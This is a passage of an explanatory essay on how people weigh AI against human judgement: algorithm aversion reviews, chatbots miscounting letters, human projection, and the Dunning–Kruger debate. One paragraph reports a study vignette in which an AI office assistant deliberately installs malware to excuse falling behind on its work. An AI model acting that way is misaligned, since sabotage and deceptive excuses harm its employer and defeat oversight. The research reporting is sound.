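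The other review, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, tries to predict when people will prefer AI and when they will prefer humans. It covers 163 studies with 82,078 participants in total, and includes the work of Dietvorst and colleagues and Logg and colleagues. According to its capability–personalization framework, people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the decision does not need to take account of them as individuals. Coders rated 93 kinds of decision on both points. The effect size (d) was 0.27 in favour of AI where both conditions held, and −0.50 elsewhere. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of a decision where people favour AI, and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples where they favour humans.

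The framework sorts the results well on average but sorts individual experiments much less well. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* repeats the analysis without eight extreme results, and the range that should contain 80 percent of new findings still runs from −0.14 to 0.67 even in the favourable category. The two reviews also disagree about robots. Lu's team found more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far the strongest toward robots, though from only 13 results.

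Neither average measures how often people are mistaken. Most of these experiments did not establish whether the human or the AI performed better, so they cannot show algorithm aversion in the strict sense. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) call a preference formed without clear evidence about performance a "softer" form of algorithm aversion. Someone who wants a human therapist, or trusts an expert over a machine of unknown quality, may be right.

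### What a few visible errors can justify

We know whether the model or the participants performed better in the admissions experiment, so we can ask where the participants went wrong. After the paid round, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants how often the model's forecasts and their own would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. The actual shares can be calculated from the average bonuses.

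| Forecasts seen beforehand | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 37% |
| Their own | 48% | 27% |
| The model's | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 37% | 32% |
| True share | 18% | 14% |

Every group was too optimistic about both forecasters. People who watched only the model correctly learned that it was worse than they had supposed. It was only slightly better than a constant guess. If the students' results were spread evenly over the percentiles, somebody who answered "50" every time would have missed by 25 points on average, against the model's 22. But these participants saw a fair sample of the model's errors and no human errors, so they didn't learn that they had overrated themselves too. Much like Ben in the invented example, they were right about the machine but far too generous about people. This misled them into rating themselves above the model, and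 given that belief, it was sensible to bet on themselves.

The choices of people who saw both are harder to defend. On average they still expected the model to do better, yet more than three quarters of them bet on themselves. The researchers asked for the estimates after the bets, so some answers may be rationalisations. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst argued in later work that people treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it is better than the human alternative.

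Losing trust faster in a machine than in a person can still be reasonable when the machine is unfamiliar. Suppose Clara thinks a new program is equally likely to be a good one, which errs in 10 percent of cases, or a poor one, which errs in 30 percent. She expects errors in 20 percent of cases, so she prefers it to a colleague who, she knows from years of working together, errs in 22 percent. The first case she checks turns out wrong. A poor program is three times as likely as a good one to make that error, so she should now think the program is 75 percent likely to be poor, expect errors in 25 percent of cases, and switch to her colleague. The same error by the colleague would hardly have changed her opinion, because she already had so much evidence about the colleague's work. This argument is weaker when participants see the results of 15 forecasts each by the machine and the person, and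 few participants can have had a long record of forecasting business students' careers.

Users may also have reason to expect a machine to repeat an error. A fixed formula that misjudges one application will misjudge every identical one, whereas a person might learn. Participants did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, but their own forecasts showed little improvement. They missed by an average of 26.7 points in the practice round and 26.6 in the paid one, although the later figure includes people who had not practised. Some users also seem to assume that a machine should be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* describes this "perfect automation schema", in which people take any machine error as proof of a basic defect but blame a human's error on circumstances. An elementary mistake could look even more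 damning because of human projection, the assumption that what is easy for people is easy for an AI.

None of these experiments tests the effect of selective news. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people errors directly, chose the practice students at random, and reported every forecast with the true result beside it. A newspaper reader learns about errors second-hand, sees mostly failures, and isn't told the total number of cases. This could damage trust more, because the reader sees few successes, or it could damage trust less, because people seem able to discount deaths they know about only from the news. Testing this would require showing some participants a random sample of a machine's forecasts and others only its worst ones, which neither Dietvorst and colleagues nor Logg and colleagues did.

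## Chatbots that fail easy questions

In 2024 people began asking chatbots how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the chatbots often answered two instead of three. The Argument, an online magazine, describes the question as the internet's standard example of a strange AI failure, and reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time. Yet OpenAI's ChatGPT had already passed an MBA course in operations management at the Wharton business school.

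A person who couldn't count the letters in a ten-letter word would probably fail a business course. Anyone who judges a chatbot the same way will expect one that miscounts letters to be bad at nearly everything.

### Why the models miscounted

The usual explanation is that a language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A language model is a program that predicts, piece by piece, how a text continues. Before the model processes a sentence, other software cuts the sentence into chunks called tokens, often several letters long, and replaces each chunk with a number. "Strawberry" might become "str", "aw" and "berry". The model then receives three numbers, and nothing about the third shows that its chunk contains two r's. The model can learn spelling only indirectly, for instance from texts in which people spell words out.

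A reader commenting on *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, points out that a model handles unusual requests with its default behaviour, predicting the next token. Nobody designed this as a way to count letters, and other methods work better. In *Incorrect count of 'r' characters in the word "strawberry"*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, people complained that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, kept miscounting. When one of them asked it to check its answer with code, it wrote a one-line program that counts the letters exactly.

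Tokenization does not explain every miscount. The software company Opper asked eleven models the question in *How many r's in Strawberry?*, and three of them answered "two". One of the three, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, but still counted two r's.

Fluent readers make a related mistake when they count the letter f in a sentence. Many overlook the f in "of", apparently because they read short, common words whole. Few people would take this as a sign of low intelligence.

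Newer models do better on "strawberry", though progress was slow. Dataconomy's *GPT-5.2 still counts two r's in strawberry* (2025) reported the old error in a model OpenAI released that December. On 28 April 2026, ChatGPT's official X account announced that the chatbot could "at long last" answer correctly. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple how many rs* (2026) reported that users promptly got wrong answers by asking about "cranberry" instead. In Opper's *How many Rs are in Strawberry?*, all six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the correct answer, three.

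By then, asking how many r's are in "strawberry" had become a poor test of counting. The web is full of discussions that include the answer, so a model can reply "three" without counting. In *How many rs in strawberrry*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user misspelled the word with four r's, and several of Google's Gemini 2.0 models still answered three. The word became famous because models failed on it, and models may later have memorized the answer. Measuring how well a model counts letters would take a random sample of words, not just the early failures or later successes on this one.

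### What an easy mistake reveals about a person

Human projection is the assumption that tasks are as easy or hard for an AI as they are for people. It matters because failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability in a person, and someone who makes this assumption would draw the same conclusion about an AI.

| Invented failure rates | Strong pupil | Weak pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 1% | 20% |
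| Hard question | 40% | 80% |

If the pupil fails an easy question, the teacher should think the pupil is 95 percent likely to be weak, because weak pupils fail such questions 20 times as often as strong ones. Weak pupils fail hard questions only twice as often, so failing one should raise the figure to 67 percent. A right answer is stronger evidence on the hard question, where the teacher should think the pupil is 75 percent likely to be strong, compared with 55 percent on the easy one.

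Pupils who struggle with easy questions usually struggle with hard ones too, so a teacher can reasonably infer from a pupil's failure on easy questions that the pupil would also do badly on hard ones. The same inference works for a machine only if the questions that are easy for people are also easy for the machine. AI researchers have known for decades that they often aren't, an observation called Moravec's paradox.

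Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, express the assumption as a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. An observer with λ = 0 judges the AI by which tasks are difficult for the AI, while one with λ = 1 judges it exactly as if it were a person.

### The 414 maths problems

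The economists Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people project in this way. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international maths test for schoolchildren, ranging from fourth grade (about age ten) to the end of high school. Adults recruited online answered 67 percent correctly, and the August 2023 version of ChatGPT answered 82 percent. The researchers measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT failed about one problem in five at every level of difficulty, including problems that nearly every adult could solve, so it did worse than people on the easiest problems and much better on the hardest.

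Next, 911 people each tried ten of the problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved each one, earning money for accurate estimates. Their average estimate was 80 percent, very close to ChatGPT's actual success rate, because two errors roughly cancelled out. They overrated ChatGPT on easy problems, putting its chance at about 90 percent for the easiest, and underrated it on hard ones, putting its chance at about 65 percent for the hardest.

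Dreyfuss and Raux also tested how people revise their expectations of ChatGPT. About 800 participants estimated its chance of solving a very hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then estimated again. By the researchers' regression estimates, expectations fell roughly 5 percentage points further after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and rose roughly 13 points further after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one. Neither difference was justified, because a problem's difficulty for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would solve it.

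In this experiment, an impressive success distorted beliefs more than an embarrassing failure did. The design may partly explain this, because participants always made predictions about a hard problem, and some may have considered a success on another hard problem more relevant.

Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection an error in itself. Most users know little about how an AI works, and judging it like a person may be a sensible start. Learning its strengths task by task would be more accurate but slower. How badly projection misleads users depends on the model, and the one in this experiment is long out of date. If a newer model fails mainly on problems that people also find hard, projection will predict its failures well.

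### Using AI for everything or for nothing

Projection can also lead people to use AI where people would do better. Dreyfuss and Raux built an experiment to show this, with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78 percent of the easy set and 23 percent of the hard set, while the AI solved 66 percent of each. Participants first made 60 practice decisions, handing each problem to the AI or to a random person and seeing whether their choice had solved it. They then decided who should solve ten further problems of each kind. The success rates imply these results:

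| Who solves the easy problems | Who solves the hard problems | Expected correct out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 13.2 |
| People | People | 10.1 |
| AI | People | 8.9 |

Someone who projects fully will not settle on the best choice, because she reduces everything she has seen of the AI to a single level of ability. If that level is higher than people's, she expects the AI to do better than people on easy problems too, and uses it for everything. If it is lower, she uses the AI for nothing and so sees no further results that could correct her. With these success rates, avoiding the AI altogether loses far more correct answers than using it everywhere.

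Dreyfuss and Raux tried to weaken projection by changing how they presented the AI. Half the participants saw "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. The other half saw a "black box", described without any reference to humans. In the Morgan group, 34 percent used the AI for everything, compared with 15 percent in the black-box group. Fifty-five percent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 percent of the black-box group.

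These figures come from a second run with only 117 people. In an earlier run with 309, fewer people also used the black box for everything, but the best choice was no more common. The researchers thought that many participants had misjudged which set was harder for people, so in the second run they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school". The black-box description also lowered participants' initial expectations of the AI, which explains part of the effect.

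### Mistakes that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux ran a further experiment on real conversations with Dewey, a chatbot on ParentData.org, a website about pregnancy and parenting founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked. When it makes a mistake, it gives a sound answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where in the car to install it would be as useless as one about the best brand of baby food, but much less strange, because a person might mishear the question that way.

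The experiment used pairs of failed conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but had rated one as a far more reasonable misunderstanding. Another 905 parents and expectant parents then each read three successful conversations and two failed ones. One group saw the reasonable failures and the other saw the strange ones.

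Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75 percent more among those who saw the strange failures. At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a list of parenting articles. The chatbot link was chosen by 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable errors and 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group (about 15 people) and 1.3 percent of the second (about 6) used the chatbot.

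The groups were judging the same chatbot, so they could not both be right. Both also saw a selected set of conversations. Two of the five were failures, although users rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as very useful.

People who evaluate AI for a living may have similar difficulties. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, showed participants images of people near railway tracks, in which a simulated AI had highlighted everyone it detected. Their ratings depended partly on whether a person could plausibly have missed the same figure, but depended most on how close the missed people were to the tracks. Although Müller had told participants that the system only had to find people and could not judge danger, they seem to have marked it down for failing to do what a train driver would do.

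### From one answer to the next

The maths problems cover a single subject, but chatbot users ask about many. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, using questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, chemistry and logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw its answer to a second question, and could then revise their estimate.

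For most randomly paired questions, seeing a chatbot's answer to one did not change people's estimate of how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to find more of them. The program predicted that people would revise their estimate 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. Someone who sees mostly failures is therefore seeing the kind of evidence that changes minds more often.

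Correct answers can mislead people too. In one example, Llama 2, a model released by Meta in 2023, correctly answered an economics question about income and saving. People who saw this became more confident that the model could do a sum with a few small numbers, but it got the sum wrong.

Vafa and colleagues explain how a better model can therefore perform worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its users know this and ask it nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus, so it is at least as good as the first at everything. Users who see it solve an advanced problem ask it all three kinds of question. If they ask a hundred of each (an invented number), it gets a third of its answers wrong, while the first model answers all of its hundred arithmetic questions correctly.

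The researchers found some evidence that people are overconfident in larger models, but it is fairly weak. They scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's predicted expectations. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest when mistakes were no worse than missed opportunities, and lowest when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99 percent sure before relying on the model. But the high-stakes scores ran only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the expectations came from the program's predictions, not from surveys about each model.

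### When easy errors did not cost more

If people always judged AI as they judge people, errors on easy tasks should also make them less willing to pay for it. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults, using preregistered predictions. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

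Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves. A successful diagram earned 50 cents. For each task the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them.

Bids fell as errors increased, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who saw failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average and those who saw failures on hard ones bid 25, but this gap was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment could have missed a difference of a cent or two, but probably not one of five cents.

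Two other results fit human projection better. Participants' general ratings of how useful AI is to them fell slightly more after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. Among participants who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, those who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard diagrams. Anthis and colleagues found the second pattern while exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

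In their belief-updating experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed each participant a single result and asked for a prediction, while Anthis and colleagues showed ten results, ordered by difficulty, followed by a summary of the error rate. They suggest that people may accept a machine with unusual weaknesses if they can see what those weaknesses are.

With a 50-cent reward for success, a tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents on average, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25 cents. Participants who had seen those success rates bid 27 and 21 cents, so they seem to have greatly undervalued the better tool. But they had to write the instructions themselves when they used it, and some may have doubted their ability to do so.

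### When one system's failure counts against others

People can also carry their judgement of a failed system over to different systems. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied this in government, with 13 preregistered studies and 3,724 participants. Some of the studies used real news articles. One example of a government failure is the automated system in Michigan that wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud. Learning that one algorithm had failed made people expect failure from another. Learning that one official had failed had a similar but smaller effect on what they expected of another official.

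Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to a tendency to see members of other groups as much alike. They asked 300 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various agents belonged to their own group. The average rating was 5.3 for people and 1.9 for algorithms. Participants also saw algorithms as more alike than people. The researchers think this impression is probably wrong in government, where agencies buy their systems from different companies or build their own.

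Most chatbot models of the 2024 generation miscounted letters, so a user who saw one fail on "strawberry" was right to expect the same from its competitors. Many products also run on the same underlying model and share its weaknesses, whereas one clerk's arithmetic errors are little evidence of another's. A failure from 2024 is weaker evidence about current chatbots, because their makers have since replaced the models that failed.

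Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) studied misconduct rather than incompetence in *The AI Double Standard*. In their first experiment, about 720 people read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version of the story, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. This lowered people's moral opinion of all assistants of the same kind, whether chatbot or human, and the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

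In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, Ezal, and 684 participants rated how likely AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group that participants rated | After neutral conduct | After misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general, when Ezal was an AI | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general, when Ezal was human | 4.05 | 4.15 |

Manoli and colleagues found that one AI's misconduct damaged the reputation of all AIs, while one person's misconduct hardly affected opinions of humanity. They call this a double standard and suggest that people see humanity as more varied and have more settled expectations of it. They changed several things between the two experiments, so they cannot tell which change produced the difference.

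Participants' opinion of AIs fell a lot after they read about an AI that sabotaged its own office, but they still thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to act immorally. Their opinion of AIs had been higher to begin with, so it had more room to fall.

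## How people rate their own performance: the Dunning–Kruger pattern

The participants in those experiments were judging AIs. Anyone who compares a machine with people also needs some idea of how good people are, and most of us know our own work best. Ben, in the first invented example, could have overrated people by overrating himself and assuming that other competent people do about as well.

In the Dunning–Kruger pattern, the best-known finding on self-rating, low scorers on a test overestimate their score by the most, while top scorers often underestimate theirs. Psychologists and statisticians have argued for more than twenty years about whether this proves that ignorant people are the most confident, as many people assume.

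### The 1999 experiments

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, ran four studies with students at Cornell University. In the first, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. On average, students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, better than about 12 percent of the group, but placed themselves at the 58th.

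Jokes are a matter of taste, so the other three studies used questions with right answers. These were logic problems from a guide to the law school admission test, grammar questions, and card puzzles. Afterwards, the students estimated how their scores ranked among their classmates'.

| Test | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
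|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (45 students) | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar (84 students) | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles (140 students) | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The bottom quarter also overestimated how many questions they had got right. They thought they had solved an average of 5.5 of the ten card puzzles, but they had solved 0.3.

One of these puzzles shows how that can happen. Four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. To check the rule, you have to turn over the A and the 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break it. Many people choose A and 7, although nothing behind the 7 could break the rule. Someone who makes this mistake will probably repeat it in similar puzzles and feel no less sure of the last answer than of the first.

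Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by arguing that the knowledge that lets someone write a grammatical sentence also lets them notice a mistake in one. A person who lacks it gives wrong answers and can't see that they are wrong, which Kruger and Dunning called a "dual burden".

To test this explanation, they invited the bottom and top quarters back several weeks after the grammar test and asked them to grade five classmates' papers. The grades that top students gave correlated 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter (a perfect match would be 1). After seeing the papers, the top students raised their estimates of their own rank, apparently because they had assumed that everybody else found the test as easy as they did. Students in the bottom quarter saw the same range of papers but did not lower their estimates.

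In the other test, half of the 140 students who had done the card puzzles took a lesson of about ten minutes on how to solve such problems, while the rest did something unrelated. Then everyone looked over their original answers. The bottom-quarter students who had taken the lesson lowered their estimate of correct answers from 5.3 to 1.0, which was close to the truth. Those who had not taken it raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

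The lesson is the strongest evidence for the dual burden, because it changed people's knowledge and their self-ratings changed with it. Only 37 students were in the bottom quarter, though, and the lesson taught them the method for the puzzles they had just got wrong. The result shows that people can't mark their own work without knowing the right method, but not how much of the gap on an ordinary grammar test comes from this.

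Kruger and Dunning thought that people overrate themselves at some things but not others. Most people know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs, and bad golfers can see where the ball went. To overestimate yourself, you need to know enough to come up with an answer that seems right. McGill University's *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Is Probably Not Real* (2021) quotes Dunning as saying that the effect "has more to do with being misinformed rather than uninformed". Someone who has no idea what the boiling point of mercury is knows that they don't know, but someone who thinks that Glasgow is the capital of Scotland feels sure. Dunning also told the article's writer that the effect "is about us, not them", and that people misuse it when they apply it to others.

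### What happens when researchers sort people by score

The statistical objection begins with an imaginary class whose students have no insight into their own performance. Every student guesses the 65th percentile, whatever their score. In a second imaginary class, the students have a little insight. Each starts at 65 and takes a third of the distance between their true rank and the middle of the class, adding it if they rank above the middle and subtracting it if they rank below.

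| Quarter of the class | Actual percentile (average) | Error if everyone guesses 65 | Guess with a little insight | Error with a little insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | +52.5 | 52.5 | +40 |
| Second | 37.5 | +27.5 | 60.8 | +23.3 |
| Third | 62.5 | +2.5 | 69.2 | +6.7 |
| Top | 87.5 | −22.5 | 77.5 | −10 |

Both classes show the Dunning–Kruger pattern, even though the students within each class all form their guesses in the same way. The weak students therefore have no special inability to judge their own performance.

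Kruger and Dunning anticipated part of this. They granted that people with very low scores have little room to underestimate themselves, and that guesses will be less extreme than scores whenever the two match only loosely. But they argued that these effects would produce errors of similar size at the top and the bottom, while their bottom quarter was off by nearly four times as much as their top quarter. That argument works only if guesses centre on the 50th percentile. Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller replied in 2002 that most people place themselves above the middle, which increases the error at the bottom and reduces it at the top. In the class where everyone guesses 65, the bottom quarter's error is 2.3 times the top quarter's, and in the class with a little insight it is exactly four times.

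*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*, a blog post by the economist Blair Fix, makes a broader version of this argument. The famous chart shows the gap between people's estimates and their scores, arranged by score. Because the score is on both sides of the comparison, random numbers will produce a similar picture.

That is true, but it would be a striking discovery if people's guesses were no better than random numbers. If students could judge their own work well, their guesses would rise in step with their scores and the gap would disappear. Dunning made a similar reply in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, arguing that the misjudgements exist whatever their cause and that only the cause is in dispute. But the claim most people cite depends on the cause. Guesses that stay flat as scores rise show that people in general know little about where they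 rank, which doesn't establish that the unskilled know less about it than the skilled.

Luck causes a further problem. Suppose that a hundred students each have an even chance of answering each of 20 questions correctly, and that all of them sensibly expect to score 10. By chance alone, the bottom quarter will score about 7 and the top quarter about 13. The bottom quarter will seem to have overestimated themselves by about three questions, but on a second test they would average about 10.

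A second test can also correct for luck on the first. Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) compared economics students' predicted exam grades with their actual grades, and used the students' other results to separate skill from luck on the day. The less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the gap was much smaller than in the raw figures.

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, reach the opposite conclusion about who is most overconfident. They reanalysed large replications of the original experiments, with thousands of participants in total, using a method that allows for randomness in both people's scores and their predictions of those scores. They grouped people by estimated true ability instead of raw score, according to Forschung und Wissen's *Dunning-Kruger-Effekt funktioniert offenbar genau andersherum* (2026). The University of Bath, where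 Dawson works, reports that people at every level were overconfident, and the most able were the most overconfident.

Removing luck can reverse the pattern, as another invented example shows. Strong students average 14 out of 20 over many tests and expect 15.5, while weak students average 8 and expect 9. The strong students overestimate themselves slightly more. One day, a lucky strong student scores 17 and seems to have underestimated herself by 1.5, while an unlucky weak student scores 5 and seems to have overestimated himself by 4. A researcher who sorts students by that day's scores will fill the top group with lucky people and the bottom group with unlucky ones, and will see the classic Dunning–Kruger pattern.

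Dawson and de Meza also explain why able people might overrate themselves. Overconfidence leads to bad decisions, but able people suffer less from it because they can more often do what they believe they can. A confident manner can therefore signal real ability, as a peacock's tail signals health. This account is attractive, but their reanalysis is recent, and its result depends on how well the statistical model separates skill from luck. Feld and colleagues also allowed for luck, but found that less skilled people were more overconfident. The tasks may explain the difference, since Feld and colleagues studied students taking an economics exam that mattered to them.

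Other studies still support Kruger and Dunning. Ehrlinger et al. (2008), a group that included both of them, found that poor performers overestimated themselves even outside the laboratory and when they had a financial incentive to be accurate. *Yes, The Dunning-Kruger Effect Really Is Real* (2022) relies mainly on work by Jansen and colleagues, who gave logic and grammar tests, each to more than 3,000 people, and compared several mathematical models of self-assessment. Jansen and colleagues concluded that low performers are worse at telling whether an answer is right. Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, asked 383 undergraduates about each answer on a 20-question English test. The low performers were highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. Asking about each answer directly tests whether people can spot their mistakes, which asking for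 an overall estimate does not.

The mechanism probably exists, but the usual chart exaggerates it, and it is doubtful that the least able people are the most overconfident. Overestimation among able people may matter more for the use of machines, because experts usually decide whether to use a formula in their own work, and the experts Meehl wrote about had declined to.

### Thinking oneself better than average

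The better-than-average effect is a separate finding, although the two often appear together. Kruger and Dunning cite surveys in which high school students saw themselves as better than their peers at leadership, writing and getting along with others. Business managers considered themselves more able than the typical manager, and football players thought they had more "football sense" than their teammates. Fortune (2023) reports the same pattern among drivers and teachers.

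Most people can be better than average if the average is a mean, though the same article calls this mathematically impossible. If nine of ten typists make one mistake a page and the other makes eleven, the mean is two, and nine of the ten are better than that. No more than half of any group can be in its top half, which is why researchers prefer to ask people for their percentile.

The mathematician Eric Gaze thinks that this effect is all the 1999 experiments found. He points out that on the logic test the bottom quarter scored about 10 out of 20 and the top quarter about 17, while both groups guessed about 14. In raw scores, neither group's guess was so bad. The percentiles look much worse because the students' scores were close together. About seven questions separated the bottom quarter from the top, a gap of 74 percentile points, so misjudging one question could move a student about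 ten places in a class of a hundred. Gaze concludes in Scientific American that very few people are truly unskilled and unaware of it.

The class as a whole guessed its logic scores almost perfectly, at 13.3 against a true average of 12.9, and yet the average student claimed to have outscored 61 percent of the class. People can know their own score and still be wrong about everyone else's. Moore and Healy (2008) therefore separate overestimation, which is thinking that you did better than you did, from overplacement, which is thinking that you did better than others when you didn't. (They add overprecision, which is being too sure that your estimate is right.)

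Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that people overestimate their own performance on difficult tasks but believe they are worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate themselves and believe they are better than others. The better-than-average effect can thus become a worse-than-average effect if the questions are hard enough. Katherine Burson, Richard Larrick and Joshua Klayman showed in 2006 that sufficiently hard tasks also reverse the Dunning–Kruger pattern, with the best performers misjudging their rank more than the worst. The same happens in the invented class if everyone guesses the 35th percentile, since the bottom quarter is then off by 22.5 points on average and the top quarter by 52.5.

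Neither effect is directly about machines, because both compare a person with other people. Someone can believe he is the best accountant in the office and still believe a calculator adds better than he does. Whether a flattering self-rating is relevant to comparisons with machines also depends on the mistake behind it.

Suppose the average person gets 12 questions out of 20 right and a machine gets 14. Dora gets 12 and knows it, but she thinks other people average 9. She shows the better-than-average effect, but she still correctly rates the machine above herself and other people. Emil also gets 12, but he thinks he and everyone else got 15. He doesn't think he is better than average, and he wrongly prefers a person to the machine. He is judging the machine against an inflated picture of human competence, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. If Moore and Healy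 are right, this kind of mistake should be most common on difficult tasks, where people overestimate their own scores.

### Rating oneself against a machine

A few experiments have asked people to compare themselves with a machine, and the results point in both directions.

Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, recruited 203 American online workers to answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. The questions came in 16 sets of 12. After each set, participants estimated how many they had got right and how many another player had got right. The other player was a person for half of the participants and an AI for the rest. The researchers chose language models that were about as accurate on each topic as the human players.

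A third of the participants never found out anyone's actual score. They expected the other person to get 0.8 more questions right than they did, and the AI to get 3.0 more. Rating themselves below another person fits Moore and Healy's findings, because trivia questions of this kind are hard, but they rated themselves much further below the AI.

The other participants saw the true scores after every set. Their estimates improved quickly over the first four to six sets and very little after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI players about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people. Some participants had a weak partner, human or AI, that got about three fewer questions right than the average participant. After seeing the true scores 16 times, they still thought this partner did about as well as they did.

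Participants also expected the AI to be about equally good at all four topics, but a person to have strong and weak ones. In fact, the people and the AIs varied in nearly the same way. When participants thought they had done badly on a set, they lowered their estimate for a human player but hardly changed it for the AI. They seem to have used their own performance to judge other people but not the AI.

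The experiment took place in January 2023, with models weaker than the chatbots most people use now. The belief was mistaken then, in the machine's favour, but it might well be correct today, because current models would probably beat nearly everyone at such questions.

Lie detection produced the opposite bias. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge ten written accounts of events such as an operation or a car accident. Half contained lies. Each came with a verdict from a fictitious AI lie detector. The researchers told some participants that it was right 89 percent of the time and others 54 percent, and they made its verdicts match.

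People may well be overconfident about their ability to detect lies. Reviews of earlier research have found that ordinary people do about as well as if they were guessing, and that police officers are not much better. People usually aren't told afterwards whether someone was lying, and Kruger and Dunning gave this kind of missing feedback as one reason people do not learn that they are unskilled.

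After the task, participants compared themselves with the detector on a scale from 1 (the algorithm is better) to 10 (I am better). Those with the accurate detector averaged 5.95, slightly above the midpoint, although everyone in the analysis had correctly recalled the detector's accuracy. When they compared the average person with the detector, they averaged 6.06. People who rated themselves higher moved further from the detector's verdicts (a correlation of 0.34), as did people who rated the average person higher (0.29).

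These departures made the judgments worse. Loconte and colleagues measured how often a method would rank a random true account as more truthful than a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The accurate detector alone scored 0.90, and people using it scored 0.76. People using the poor detector scored 0.57 and that detector alone scored 0.54, a difference that could be due to chance.

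The correlation does not prove that overrating human skill caused the departures. Participants gave their ratings after the task, so some who had overruled the machine may have rated themselves highly to justify it. A correlation of 0.34 leaves almost nine tenths of the variation between people unexplained. Participants departed furthest from the detector when it classified someone as lying with high confidence, and reluctance to call a stranger a liar explains that at least as well as vanity. It might also be wise to distrust any lie detector said to be 89 percent accurate, since Loconte and colleagues note that real ones range from about 60 to 90 percent and often fail on new kinds of material.

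Together, the two experiments suggest that people overrate machines at looking up facts and underrate them at judging other people. The pooled experiments on AI preference found roughly the same divide between appreciation and aversion. This difference between tasks means that nobody can predict from the Dunning–Kruger pattern or the better-than-average effect alone whether people will favor themselves or the machine.

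### The feeling of understanding a human decision

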